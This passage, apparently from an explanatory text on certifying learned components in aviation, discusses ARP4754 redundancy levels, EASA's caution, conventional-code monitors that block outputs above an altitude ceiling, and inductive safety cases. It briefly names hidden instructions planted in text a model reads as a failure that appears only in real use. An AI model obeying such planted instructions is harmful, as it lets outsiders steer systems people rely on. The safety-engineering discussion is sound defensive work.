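Redundancy can also lower the assurance level each part needs. Under ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can use one item at level A with an independent one at level C, or two independent items at level B. If the failure would be major, two independent items at level D can replace one at level C. Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader follows this pattern. Different structures alone do not make two networks independent. If the team trained both on the same labels, both would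 have learned to ignore the same distant aircraft because of a faulty decoder.

EASA is more cautious here. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not allow a lower level simply because the learned part belongs to a larger system. A European applicant therefore can't assume that adding a conventional backup will bring a learned function within the permitted levels, even if the backup improves the calculated safety.

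Monitors can't do much about missed helicopters, but they work well when a dangerous output is easy to recognise. For the altitude function, a few lines of conventional code could reject any recommendation above the aircraft's certified ceiling. The network could still make poor recommendations, but the code would block any above the ceiling, so the network's error rate would matter less.

### Safety cases that rest on induction

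Outside aviation, developers increasingly present such reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. In a traditional case, engineers reason mostly deductively, breaking the main claim into smaller claims about components and supporting these with design checks, test coverage and formal proofs. The reasoning for AI systems is more inductive and statistical, because developers discover much of what a system can do by evaluating it after training.

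The direct route combines deduction and induction. The test-set bound is a theorem, so the limit follows deductively from the measurement if the premises hold. The step from past flights to future ones is inductive, since no theorem can show that next year's traffic will resemble this year's. A safety case for the detector would have to present premise 4 as a separate claim with its own evidence, such as flight records. Otherwise, a reader might think the 99 per cent confidence covers it.

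Lee and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with generative and agentic systems, identify three problems with arguing from evaluations. Unexpected behaviour may appear only under conditions close to real use, for example when someone hides instructions in text the model reads. There may be no agreed right answer to measure against, so developers compare the system with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. An application may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

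These problems affect the detector much less because it can only draw rectangles, people can usually agree whether a picture contains an aircraft, and its weights stay frozen. Lee and colleagues propose linking safety cases to live measurements and updating them as the system changes. For an aircraft, the team can do this at each planned update, after comparing the old and new versions. A team that builds on a language model hosted by another company may not be able to keep using the version it tested, and premise 3 can fail the first time the supplier updates the model.
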